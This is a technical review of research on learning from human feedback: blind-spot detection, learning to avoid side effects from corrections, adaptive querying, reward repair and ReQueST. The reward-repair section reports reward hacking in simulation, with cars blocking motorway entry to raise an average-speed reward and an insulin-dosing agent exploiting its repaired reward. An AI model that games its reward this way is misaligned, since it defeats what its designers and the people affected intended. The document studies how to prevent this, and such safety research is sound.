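Evidence from other labelling tasks is mixed. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes simulations in which Dawid-Skene beat majority voting by six to seven percentage points, and by about nine to eleven when annotators were more likely to miss a positive case than to raise a false alarm. But *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting won, with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. Majority voting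 works when most labels on each item are right. It is poorly suited to blind-spot data because most labels on a blind spot may be "acceptable".

The algorithm covers only states that have received labels. To predict labels for the rest, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the features available to the agent. States with more certain labels had more weight in training. Blind spots were rare, and if one state in twenty is a blind spot, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 95% of the time. The researchers therefore repeated the blind-spot examples until there were as many of them as safe examples.

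Repeating examples makes blind spots look more common than they are. To compensate, the researchers held out 30% of the data and used it to choose a threshold, the predicted probability above which the agent treats a state as a blind spot. They set it so that the share of flagged states matched Dawid-Skene's estimate of the share of blind spots in the training data. If that estimate is too low, the threshold ends up too high and the agent rarely asks for help.

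### How well each form of feedback revealed blind spots

The researchers tested the method on two simple computer games, each with an original version for training and a modified version that served as the real world. In Catcher, a fruit falls from the top of the screen and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. During training, the agent earned more the closer the paddle was to the spot below the fruit. In the modified version, some of the fruit on the right was bad. The agent earned more by moving away from bad fruit and lost 100 points when it was directly below one. The agent could observe the fruit's position but not its type, so it moved towards all fruit.

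The oracle was a program trained on the modified game with the fruit types visible. For each action, it calculated how much total reward the agent would lose compared with the best action. A *strict* oracle accepted only the best action. A *lenient* oracle in Catcher accepted everything except the 5% of possible mistakes that lost the most reward. Leniency leaves fewer blind spots to find and makes action mismatches a less reliable sign of them, since many actions that differ from the oracle's are acceptable.

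The researchers measured accuracy with the F1-score, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted blind spots that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real blind spots that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that finds every blind spot but also raises one false alarm per blind spot scores 0.67. In the table, "seen" states had received feedback and "unseen" states had not.

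| Feedback in Catcher | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-acceptable | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random-action mismatch | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demo-acceptable | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demo-action mismatch | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

Random feedback was almost perfect with the strict oracle, even when the labels came only from comparing actions. The draws covered the whole game, including the states close to bad fruit, because a state in Catcher is three numbers and the program could put the paddle and the fruit anywhere. The scores show how much the other methods lose by following a route, but they are weak evidence of how random feedback would work on a real car.

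With the strict oracle, corrections did no better than demonstrations. The oracle interrupted as soon as the agent departed from the best action, so the agent followed almost the same route the oracle would have taken. The lenient oracle waited until an action was dangerous, which let the agent get closer to the bad fruit. Corrections then scored 0.636 on seen states, against 0.084 for demo-acceptable. Both have equally reliable labels, so the difference comes from the states they cover.

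A competent player moves away from a bad fruit while it is still far off, so a demonstration contains no states close to one. The agent on its own would head straight for those states. More demonstrations from the same expert don't fill this gap, because the expert avoids the danger every time. In this task, demonstrations from a better player cover fewer of the agent's mistakes.

Reviewing the mismatches lowered the score for demonstrations from 0.209 to 0.084. The review removed the false alarms, but it left so few unacceptable labels that Dawid-Skene could no longer estimate how common blind spots were. Without the review, some of the false alarms happened to fall on states that did call for caution.

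### Asking for help during the game

Predicting blind spots is meant to prevent serious mistakes, so the researchers also let the agent query the oracle while it played. The agent followed its policy from the simulator until its model flagged a state as a blind spot. It then asked the oracle for the best action, took it, and returned to its policy.

They ran this test on both games. In FlappyBird, the agent steered a bird through gaps between pipes by flapping upwards or letting gravity pull it down. It earned 10 points for each pipe it passed and lost 10 for a crash, with a small bonus for flying high. In the modified version, some pipes were copper and caused strong winds near the ground. The agent lost 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe, but it could not tell copper from steel. The lenient oracle in this game rejected the worst 30% of possible mistakes.

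| FlappyBird | Reward, strict oracle | Steps on which it asked | Reward, lenient oracle | Steps on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Demo-acceptable | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demo-action mismatch | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With the lenient oracle, corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while the agent asked on only 14% of steps. Demonstrations with action mismatches closed 39% of the gap and required the agent to ask more often. Corrections were clearly the best of the three here, but an average reward of −125 means the agent was still making mistakes that carried large penalties.

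Demonstrations with reviewed mismatches led to lower rewards than no help. At the start of a demonstration, the oracle flew low. The agent would have flown higher, but a single flap was not yet dangerous, so the review marked those early states as safe. During play, the agent therefore didn't ask for help in those states, kept climbing, and reached heights that no demonstration had covered. The paper gives no error margins for these rewards, so it is unclear whether asking on 5% of steps was really worse than never asking.

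Random states gave the best predictions in Catcher, but the FlappyBird results include no random-feedback condition, so they don't show whether random states would also have earned the agent more reward.

### Why better predictions did not always earn more reward

In Catcher, the methods ranked differently on the two measures. With the lenient oracle, demonstrations with action mismatches scored 0.209 on seen states, while corrections scored 0.636. Yet the agent that learned from the demonstrations earned more reward.

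The false alarms explain this. The model trained on demonstrations flagged every state in which the oracle had acted differently, including harmless ones far from a bad fruit. When the agent asked for help there, the oracle told it to move away, so it never got near the danger. These unnecessary questions lowered the F1-score but did not reduce the reward, because asking carried no penalty. In the extreme case, an agent that always asks treats every state as a blind spot, so most of its alarms may be false, yet it earns the highest reward. Comparing two methods fairly requires looking at both the reward and the number of questions, and deciding how heavily to penalize each interruption of the helper.

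Corrections had a different weakness, because the oracle always steered the agent away before it reached the most dangerous states. Those states received no labels, although labels would have been most useful there. When a game began close to a bad fruit, the agent had no information about that state and did not ask for help.

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues confirmed this by letting the agent play without interruptions while the oracle only recorded labels. The resulting model did much better, but collecting data this way would be unacceptable on a real road. As a safer substitute, they used the recorded steps to estimate which states tend to follow which, then extended each unacceptable label to the states the agent would probably have reached next. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the mistakes happen, but it can mark safe states as dangerous, which makes the agent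 ask more often than it needs to.

The two measures diverge even more sharply elsewhere in the same paper. The researchers replaced the perfect demonstrator with one that chose at random among acceptable actions. This should have made the labels worse, since it produced more mismatches, but the results in Catcher with 50,000 labels were as follows.

| Demonstrator | Accuracy of Dawid-Skene | F1-score, seen states | Reward with the oracle on call | Steps on which the agent asked |
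|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | 0.477 | 0.134 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Takes any acceptable action | 0.929 | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15% |

With a perfect demonstrator, there were two kinds of safe state. On the left of the screen, where nothing had changed, the agent and the oracle always agreed. On the right, they sometimes disagreed even when the agent's action was acceptable. Dawid-Skene divides states into only two groups, and it separated states with no mismatches from all the others, so it classified many safe states as blind spots. The less consistent demonstrator caused some mismatches everywhere, which made safe states look more alike, and blind spots stood out because they had many more mismatches.

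The better model earned less because Dawid-Skene underestimated how common blind spots were, which set the model's threshold too high. When the researchers supplied the true share, the model trained on the less consistent demonstrator earned much more than the one trained on the perfect demonstrator. No real agent would know the true share, so they also tried using a third of the labels on perfect demonstrations, to estimate the share cautiously, and the rest on less consistent ones. That also raised the reward. The problem was therefore in the last step of the pipeline, and could not have been found from an F1-score alone.

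### Observers who make mistakes

In the 2018 experiments, the oracle saw everything, never made a mistake and reacted instantly, which people can't do reliably. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a person's correction will arrive late, so the agent may attach it to the wrong action. If the driver grabs the wheel a second after the car should have pulled over, the agent could label a state in which the car was doing nothing wrong. Under the rule for corrections, that one misplaced label would be enough for the agent to treat a safe state as a certain blind spot.

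The 2019 follow-up replaced the perfect oracle with a simulated human that had its own blind spots. In a driving game, the agent had never encountered ambulances and the simulated human had never encountered trucks. The researchers trained one model to predict the agent's blind spots and another to predict the human's, then gave control to whichever was less likely to be in a blind spot. This did almost as well as the best possible division of control in both games tested.

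The method had to identify which differences between the simulator and the world mattered. Trees were green in the simulator but red in the human's demonstrations. A version that used every available feature associated red trees with blind spots, and because red trees were everywhere, it always gave control to the human. The full method first selected the features that helped predict the human's actions, and ignored the trees. If the human and the agent disagreed and none of those features was present, it treated the disagreement as a random human error. As a result, it coped better than the simpler methods when the simulated human made more random errors, although its reward still fell.

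In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) showed the effect of leaving out such an allowance for error. They simulated an agent that could not tell red from green and inferred its blind spots from its actions. When 30% of those actions were random, a model with no noise term treated the random ones as evidence of further blind spots. Adding the term made the estimates more accurate. Ramakrishnan writes in *selected publications* that the method also recovered the blind spots of human users, but these were the people whose mistakes it diagnosed, not observers correcting an agent.

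## Using corrections to learn about side effects

The agents in the blind-spot experiments learned when to ask for help, but their policies stayed the same. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses similar feedback to change what a deployed agent does. The agent keeps the reward for its task and learns a separate penalty for *negative side effects*, which are undesired effects of its actions, such as the dirty rug, that its model of the task leaves out.

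In the fuller 2022 study, Saisubramanian and colleagues divide the method into three steps. The agent collects feedback on its actions, fits a model that predicts the penalty in states without feedback, and then plans a new policy using both the task reward and the predicted penalties. The method is meant for harm that is unwelcome but not dangerous. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it better to rewrite the reward when side effects are dangerous, even though the system then needs extensive testing before it can be deployed again.

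### How far the agent may go out of its way

The agent ranks its two objectives *lexicographically*. In a strict ranking of this kind, the second objective matters only when options tie on the first, which would make the penalty almost useless. The robot would compare side effects only between equally fast routes, so it would still take the faster route over the rug.

Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore allow some *slack*, the amount of task reward that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Write $V_1^\pi$ for the expected task reward of a policy $\pi$, $V_1^*$ for the highest achievable, and $\delta$ for the slack. The agent picks the policy with the smallest expected penalty among those that satisfy

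$$V_1^* - V_1^\pi \le \delta$$

Suppose the robot in the box example can also cut across a corner of the rug, where only one move does harm.

| Route | Task reward | Harm | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | −12 | 30 | 0 |
| Across one corner | −14 | 10 | 2 |
| All the way round | −16 | 0 | 4 |

With a slack of 3, the robot cuts the corner, and with a slack of 4, it goes all the way round. Subtracting the harm from the task reward would also work here, but the owner would have to decide how many extra moves are worth making to avoid dirtying a rug. With slack, the owner only has to decide how much longer the job may take.

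An algorithm can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all harm. It solves the task, removes every action that has a side effect, and solves the task again. The slack is the difference between the two results, here $|-12-(-16)| = 4$. If a rug covers the whole floor, no solution remains, and the owner has to choose the slack. The owner may want to allow less slack in other cases, because the agent will use all of it even for a tiny reduction in harm.

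The algorithm needs accurate labels for which actions do harm. With mistaken labels, it would also remove harmless actions, and might require too much slack or find no way to complete the task.

### How an interruption becomes training data

If the person watching the agent stays silent, the action the agent took gets a penalty of 0, and the other actions in that state get no label. If the person interrupts and suggests a different action, that action gets a penalty of 0, and every other action in that state gets a fixed penalty $k$. In the experiments, $k$ was 10, the largest penalty in the problem.

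Suppose the robot is about to push the box left onto the rug. The owner stops the robot and tells it to go up, although going down or right would have been just as harmless.

| Action | True penalty | Label after the interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Left, onto the rug | 10 | 10 |
| Up, as the owner suggested | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 |

Two of the four labels are wrong. In general, if $m$ of the available actions are acceptable, an interruption produces $m-1$ false penalties. An agent in a narrow corridor with one safe move therefore gets no false penalties, while most of the penalties are false for an agent with many acceptable options.

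The rule can also make harmful actions look safe. When every action does some harm, the person suggests the least harmful one, and the agent records its penalty as 0 even if the true penalty is 5.

False penalties do less damage than these examples suggest. The agent still has one known acceptable action in that state, and the slack limits how much task reward it can lose by avoiding harm that isn't real. The model also averages over similar states. In the box task, its inputs are only the surface type and whether the robot is pushing the box, not the robot's coordinates. If the robot has pushed the box down across bare floor nine times without being interrupted, one false penalty of 10 raises the predicted penalty for that move to only about 1.

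### Corrections needed few samples

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested several forms of feedback in the box task and a driving task, both on 15 by 15 grids. In the driving task, a car could move slowly at a cost of 2 or fast at a cost of 1. The splash from driving fast through a puddle did mild harm, or severe harm if pedestrians were nearby. As in the box task, the penalty was 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. The researchers used five layouts of each task, allowed up to 7,000 queries, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

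When the agent could avoid all harm, corrections reduced harm with few samples. Random queries greatly reduced it with 500 samples. So did strict approval, in which the person rejects any randomly chosen action that does harm. Lenient approval, in which the person rejects only severely harmful actions, did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but they did not always minimise harm, even with a larger budget. As in the blind-spot experiments, they missed states the demonstrator had not visited and contained too few examples of harmful actions.

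Saisubramanian and colleagues say corrections are efficient because the person names an acceptable action in each state. The way they count feedback may also contribute, since one interruption in a four-action state produces four labels, while a random query produces one. The budget counts queries or feedback signals but not the time the person spends watching.

The researchers then arranged the surfaces in the box task so that every route caused some harm, and set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval did worse than before because it gives mild and severe harm the same label. Corrections also use only two labels but still did well, probably because the person's suggestion identifies the least harmful action. Demonstrations now did as well as the other methods.

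A competing method that subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward did poorly at every budget when it used penalties learned from random queries. When given the true penalties, it sometimes performed almost as well as an ideal agent. This suggests that ranking the objectives makes an agent less sensitive to errors in the learned penalties, although the researchers had to adapt the competing method to their setting.

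Random sampling covered more of the state space than the other forms of feedback. Coverage was narrowest when the agent explored a simulator by itself, mixing random actions with its usual policy. The agent still learned to avoid harm in a reasonable number of episodes, because the states near its usual route were often the ones that mattered for its task.

Saisubramanian and colleagues list two biases in corrections: states along a route depend on each other, and acceptable alternatives can be wrongly penalized. They also concede that their simulated person responded immediately and correctly, which real people often do not.

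### When the agent's state leaves out the rug

Like the prediction of blind spots, the method works only if harm correlates with features the agent already has, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein point out in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020). The 2022 study tested this by removing features from the model. In the box task, the researchers removed the surface type and left only whether the robot was pushing the box. In the driving task, they left only the car's speed. The agent became worse at avoiding harm in both tasks.

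For example, suppose the robot pushes the box on every move and receives the exact penalties for its 12-move route over the rug. Three moves get a penalty of 10 and nine get 0. Without the surface type, the model can learn only the average, 2.5 per move. It then predicts a total penalty of 30 for the route over the rug and 40 for the 16-move route around it, so the robot keeps driving over the rug. More feedback would not help, because any constant penalty per move gives the shorter route a lower total.

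In such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the environment, for example by covering the rug with a protective sheet. They tested this in a version of the box task with 24 possible changes to the room. A simulated designer needed to see at most five of the robot's runs to choose a change that prevented the harm. An agent that learned from feedback failed in the same test, but it had no slack, so it could not have taken a longer route even with perfect information.

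### Choosing where to ask and in what form

Each form of feedback has different weaknesses, so an agent may learn more from a mixture. In the simulations from *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, agents needed less feedback to avoid side effects when they learned from corrections alone than when they learned from the other forms. Combining forms generally helped, but the best order varied by task. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in a task where the robot could not avoid breaking vases.

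*Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the agent choose which states to ask about and which form of feedback to request. The agent groups states with similar features and asks about at least one state from each group. It then compares the answers with its model's predictions and asks more questions about the groups where the predictions were worst.

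The version of *Adaptive Querying* published in 2026 measures this error with the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{l} p(l) \ln \frac{p(l)}{q(l)}$$

Here $l$ runs over no harm, mild harm and severe harm. For a given state, $p(l)$ is the share of actions with label $l$ according to the feedback, and $q(l)$ is the share the model predicted. Suppose the model predicted that all four actions were safe, but the feedback shows that one does severe harm. The formula would divide by zero, so we use predicted shares of 0.01 for severe harm and 0.99 for no harm. The divergence is then $0.75\ln(0.75/0.99) + 0.25\ln(0.25/0.01) = 0.60$, and the agent asks more about similar states. But the measure compares only the shares, so it can miss errors about which action does harm. If the model predicts severe harm from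 moving left when the harm comes from moving right, the shares match and the divergence is 0.

To choose a form of feedback $f$, the agent calculates a score for each one and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\, C(f)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f + \epsilon}}$$

The person will provide this form with probability $\psi(f)$, and doing so takes effort $C(f)$. $V_f$ is the divergence that remains after the model has trained on the answers, so a lower value means that the model learned more. For example, if approval has a probability of 0.9, an effort of 1 and a remaining divergence of 0.6, the first term is 1.5. If corrections have a probability of 0.6, an effort of 2 and a remaining divergence of 0.1, it is 3, so the agent would ask for corrections despite the extra effort. The second term favours forms the agent has rarely received. In this term, $t$ is the current round,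 $n_f$ is the number of times the agent has received this form and $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

In three simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than its competitors. In the outdoor navigation task, however, its average cost was 64.8 with a query budget of 400, compared with 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51.4 for one that knew about all of them. The method adds the learned penalties to the task reward, with no limit (slack) on how much the task cost can rise to avoid side effects.

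### A test with 30 people and a robot arm

The 2026 version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* also includes a study with 30 participants. A robot arm had to carry a soft toy and a hard box across a table without hitting obstacles, some of them fragile. Each participant taught the robot with four methods. They rated their workload from 1 to 7 and the robot's competence from 1 to 9.

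| How the robot chose its questions | Average penalty | Standard error | Workload | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive choice of states and form | 3.83 | 1.21 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Competing method that estimates how reliable the person is | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive choice of states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Random states, adaptive choice of form | 11.55 | 1.57 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

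Choosing the states well made a large difference, since the average penalty was three times as high with random states. The advantage over the competing method is much less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is smaller than the adaptive method's standard error. The evidence that adaptive questions reduce workload is also weak, because the only significant difference in workload between the four methods was between random states and the competing method. Among the forms of feedback, participants found approval less demanding than demonstrations, but corrections did not differ significantly from either.

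Participants in this study corrected the robot when it asked, rather than interrupting it while it worked. The robot first showed its intended action in a simulation. If the participant judged the action unsafe, the real arm moved to that position and the participant pushed it in a safer direction. Participants didn't have to catch a mistake in time, and the robot could ask about any position. This is practical for an arm above a table but would be much harder for a car in traffic.

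### Repairing a faulty reward with comparisons

An agent can also keep its original reward and learn what to add to it from preference comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used this approach against *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designer wrote but behaves in a way the designer did not want. In one simulation, a reward for average speed led self-driving cars to block other vehicles from entering a motorway.

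Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned adjustment $g$ to the designer's reward $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call $g$ a correction, but nobody interrupts the agent. The agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares its trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates human drivers. The method then updates $g$ and repeats these steps.

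A comparison usually leaves several possible repairs. The original reward gives the route over the rug −12 and the way round −16, but the owner prefers the way round. The method could raise the second total or lower the first. It favours lowering the first, because designers' rewards usually fail by scoring bad behaviour too highly. The loss function builds in this preference:

$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

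$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the cross-entropy loss from the 2017 method, and $g(\tau)$ is the total adjustment along a trajectory $\tau$. The second term discourages changes where the original reward already agrees with the judge. Where they disagree, the third term discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds, so the method can still raise rewards if the designer set them too low.

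In the rug example, a total adjustment of −8 lowers the score of the route over the rug to −20, which raises the predicted probability that the owner prefers the way round from 0.02 to 0.98. The adjustment is enough to change the robot's route, although it is much smaller than the 30 units of harm.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small gardening game. Averaged over three runs, it matched or beat every competing method by the end of training in all four. Replacing the new loss with the standard one made the results worse and less stable. A competing method that also learned an addition to the designer's reward, but did not use the reference policy, needed more comparisons in every task except traffic, even with the new loss. So both the new loss and the comparisons with a reference policy seem to matter.

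A program made all the comparisons, and it judged whole trajectories, which lasted 5,760 steps in the insulin task. A person would find trajectories that long very hard to compare. The agent could also still exploit the repaired reward for insulin dosing, since its policy eventually got worse with longer training on that reward.

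## The states the agent never visits

An agent that learns from corrections gets labels only for the states it reaches. If the box-pushing robot's route does not pass the stairs, its owner never has to stop it there, and the robot learns nothing about stairs. This matters because corrections are meant to change what the robot does. Once it has learned to keep off the rug, its new route may lead past the stairs.

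### How a new route raises the error

Suppose a model predicts whether the owner would object to what the robot does in state $s$, and let $e(s)$ be the probability that the prediction is wrong. Write $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ for the share of the old policy's visits that go to $s$, and $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ for the same share after an update. The expected errors are

$$E_{\text{old}} = \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s)\,e(s), \qquad E_{\text{new}} = \sum_s d_{\text{new}}(s)\,e(s)$$

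and the difference between them is

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}} = \sum_s \big(d_{\text{new}}(s) - d_{\text{old}}(s)\big)\,e(s)$$

The model is the same under the old and new policies, and only the mix of states has changed. Its average error rises if the new policy spends more time in states where the model is often wrong. That is likely, because the model has had the least feedback in states the old policy seldom visited.

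For example, suppose the robot passes the stairs in 1 of every 100 deliveries, or *episodes*, under the old policy. The probability that the owner watches 50 episodes without seeing it near the stairs is $0.99^{50}$, or 0.61. The owner would have to watch about 300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it there at least once.

Now suppose the model is always wrong about the stairs and wrong in 5% of the other episodes. Its error under the old policy is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, or about 6%. If an update sends the robot past the stairs in 60% of episodes, the error becomes $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.05$, or 62%. Testing the model on the old episodes would still show an error of about 6%.

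### Why it still makes sense to follow the agent

Feedback along the robot's route uses the owner's time on states that matter now. The route around the rug covers about 16 of the 225 cells, so 93% of random queries would be about cells the robot does not currently enter.

Repeated collection also follows the policy as it changes. After the update, the probability that five episodes in a row miss the stairs is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. A gap that could easily go unnoticed for 50 episodes before the update will almost certainly show up within five. Continued feedback helped the Pong agent for the same reason.

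Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recommend collecting feedback on situations roughly like those the system will meet in use, plus extra examples that are difficult for the reward model. They also point out that collecting new labels too often wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

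Collecting more feedback on the states the agent visits doesn't help if the agent has wrongly learned to avoid a state, because it never goes back there. Feedback also comes too late if the agent's first visit to a state is a disaster.

### How a wrong estimate can sustain itself

When the reward model and the policy train together, each affects the other's training data. Casper and colleagues describe how behaviour that the reward model overrates becomes more common in the feedback data, while behaviour that it underrates disappears. Errors can build up this way and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied behaviour.

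Continued feedback usually corrects the agent when it overrates an action, as it did in the Atari games. But if the agent underrates a harmless action, it stops taking that action, and nobody gets the chance to correct the mistake.

The false penalties in Saisubramanian and colleagues' method can have this effect. If an interruption wrongly penalizes moving down, the robot avoids that move afterwards. The owner's silence when the robot moved down would clear the penalty, but the robot no longer makes that move, so the penalty stays unless similar states supply better evidence.

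In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) found signs of this problem in the 2017 method for learning from comparisons. If the agent reaches an excellent state it has never seen, the reward model, which hasn't been trained on that state, gives it a roughly random score, probably lower than that of a fairly good state the agent already knows. Training then steers the agent away from the new state, so the reward model gets no more clips that could correct the score.

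Freire and colleagues tested the method on small diagnostic tasks, with a program making the comparisons. In one task, the agent has to choose correctly at ten forks in a row, and it earns nothing if it makes a single wrong turn. With two options at each fork, random play succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. The method did worse on this task than algorithms that copied an expert. In another task, they added irrelevant random numbers to what the agent observed. The average score was higher with 50 of these numbers than with 5 or 500. They suspect that some randomness helped by keeping the agent from settling on one behaviour too early.

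### Exploring on purpose

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try things it would not otherwise do. Freire and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, with 15 runs per task:

| Change to the method | Result |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance of a random action at each step when recording clips for comparison | About as good as the original or much better on every task |
| A bonus for behaviour that is rare in the comparisons | Much better on the ten forks, but poor on two tasks with many possible states, perhaps because the agent explored too much |
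| Slower training of the policy | Slightly better on the ten forks |

Random actions were the most reliable choice in these simulations, where a wrong move causes no damage. If the box-pushing robot acted randomly 10% of the time, it would make at least one random move in 81% of its 16-move deliveries. That may be acceptable next to a rug, but not at the top of the stairs, where a wrong move could cause a fall.

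### Giving rare visits more weight

Importance weighting needs no new behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues used it on old comparisons, and it works in the same way for visited states, each of which gets the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}$$

In the stairs example, an episode that passes the stairs gets a weight of $0.6/0.01 = 60$, and any other episode gets $0.4/0.99 = 0.40$. If one of the 50 episodes passed the stairs, it would carry three quarters of the total weight. The 50 episodes would then be only about as informative as 1.8 equally weighted ones, as estimated by the standard formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If none of them passed the stairs, which happens 61% of the time, there would be no stairs episode to give more weight to.

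The agent usually doesn't know how often each policy visits a state, but it does know how likely each policy is to choose an action. For a whole trajectory $\tau$, the probabilities that describe the world are the same under both policies and cancel out:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

These ratios multiply, so weights can become extreme on long routes. Ten moves that are each 1.5 times as likely under the new policy give a weight of about 58.

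Ackermann and colleagues prove how much large weights can hurt. Let $W$ be the largest weight, $N$ the number of comparisons, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of how easily the reward model can fit noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reweighted model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

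The second term shrinks with the square root of $N$, so a weight of 60 requires 3,600 times as many comparisons as a weight of 1 to keep that term equally small.

The method also requires the old policy to be able to produce anything the new one can. Language models meet this condition in theory because they give every possible response some probability. But a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a set of 100,000 comparisons.

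*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes an alternative that keeps adapting the reward model to the language model's current responses. This sped up training and improved results on a separate test set. But like the similar method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, it can't reveal new objections.

### Adding some random queries

Random queries don't depend on where the agent goes. Suppose the owner also answers 50 of them, and 9 of the 225 cells are close enough to the stairs to reveal the danger. The probability that all 50 queries miss these cells is $0.96^{50}$, or 13%. Adding the queries to the 50 watched episodes lowers the probability of learning nothing about the stairs from 61% to 8%.

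That is a large improvement for little work, and it agrees with the near-perfect scores for random feedback in Catcher. But the improvement depends on the grid being small. If only one cell revealed the danger, 50 random queries would miss it 80% of the time. With camera images, the software first needs a way to generate situations that could occur.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ReQueST. Earlier methods could learn about an unsafe state only after the agent had been there, as Leike and Reddy explain in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019). In ReQueST, the agent instead visits the state in a simulator that a neural network has learned from recordings of earlier behaviour.

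The software generates imaginary trajectories in this simulator, and a person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns from the labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. The agent acts in the real environment only after this process ends, and it uses the simulator to plan ahead.

To choose a trajectory $\tau$, the software maximizes

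$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory according to the simulator, and $J(\tau)$ measures how useful feedback on it would be. A high $\lambda$ favours realistic trajectories, and a low one favours informative ones. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$:

| What the software searches for | What the person's labels can correct |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on which several reward models disagree | Uncertain predictions |
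| Behaviour with the highest predicted reward | Overrating |
| Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward | Ignorance of unsafe states |
| Behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | Gaps in coverage |

Reddy and colleagues included low-reward behaviour to collect examples of unsafe states. Including it should also help against the loop that Casper and colleagues describe, because people then judge behaviour that the agent would avoid.

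In the main experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square without entering a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started beside the goal, so it almost never went near the trap. In the final test it started beside the trap. Agents that had learned from feedback on their real behaviour never reached the goal, and 75% of their attempts ended in the trap. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, but according to a chart by Leike and Reddy, it reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of attempts.

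A program supplied the labels, and the researchers designed the task so that following the agent would fail. They also let the software place the agent anywhere in the square, whether or not it could have reached that position. Choosing positions at random also worked but took more labels.

The results were different in an image-based car-racing game. An agent trained on random driving in the simulator did much worse than one trained on the chosen queries, and the best queries showed situations that were possible according to the simulator. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unrealistic images hard to judge.

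### ReQueST with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with people. An agent moved around a simulated 3D arena and collected up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

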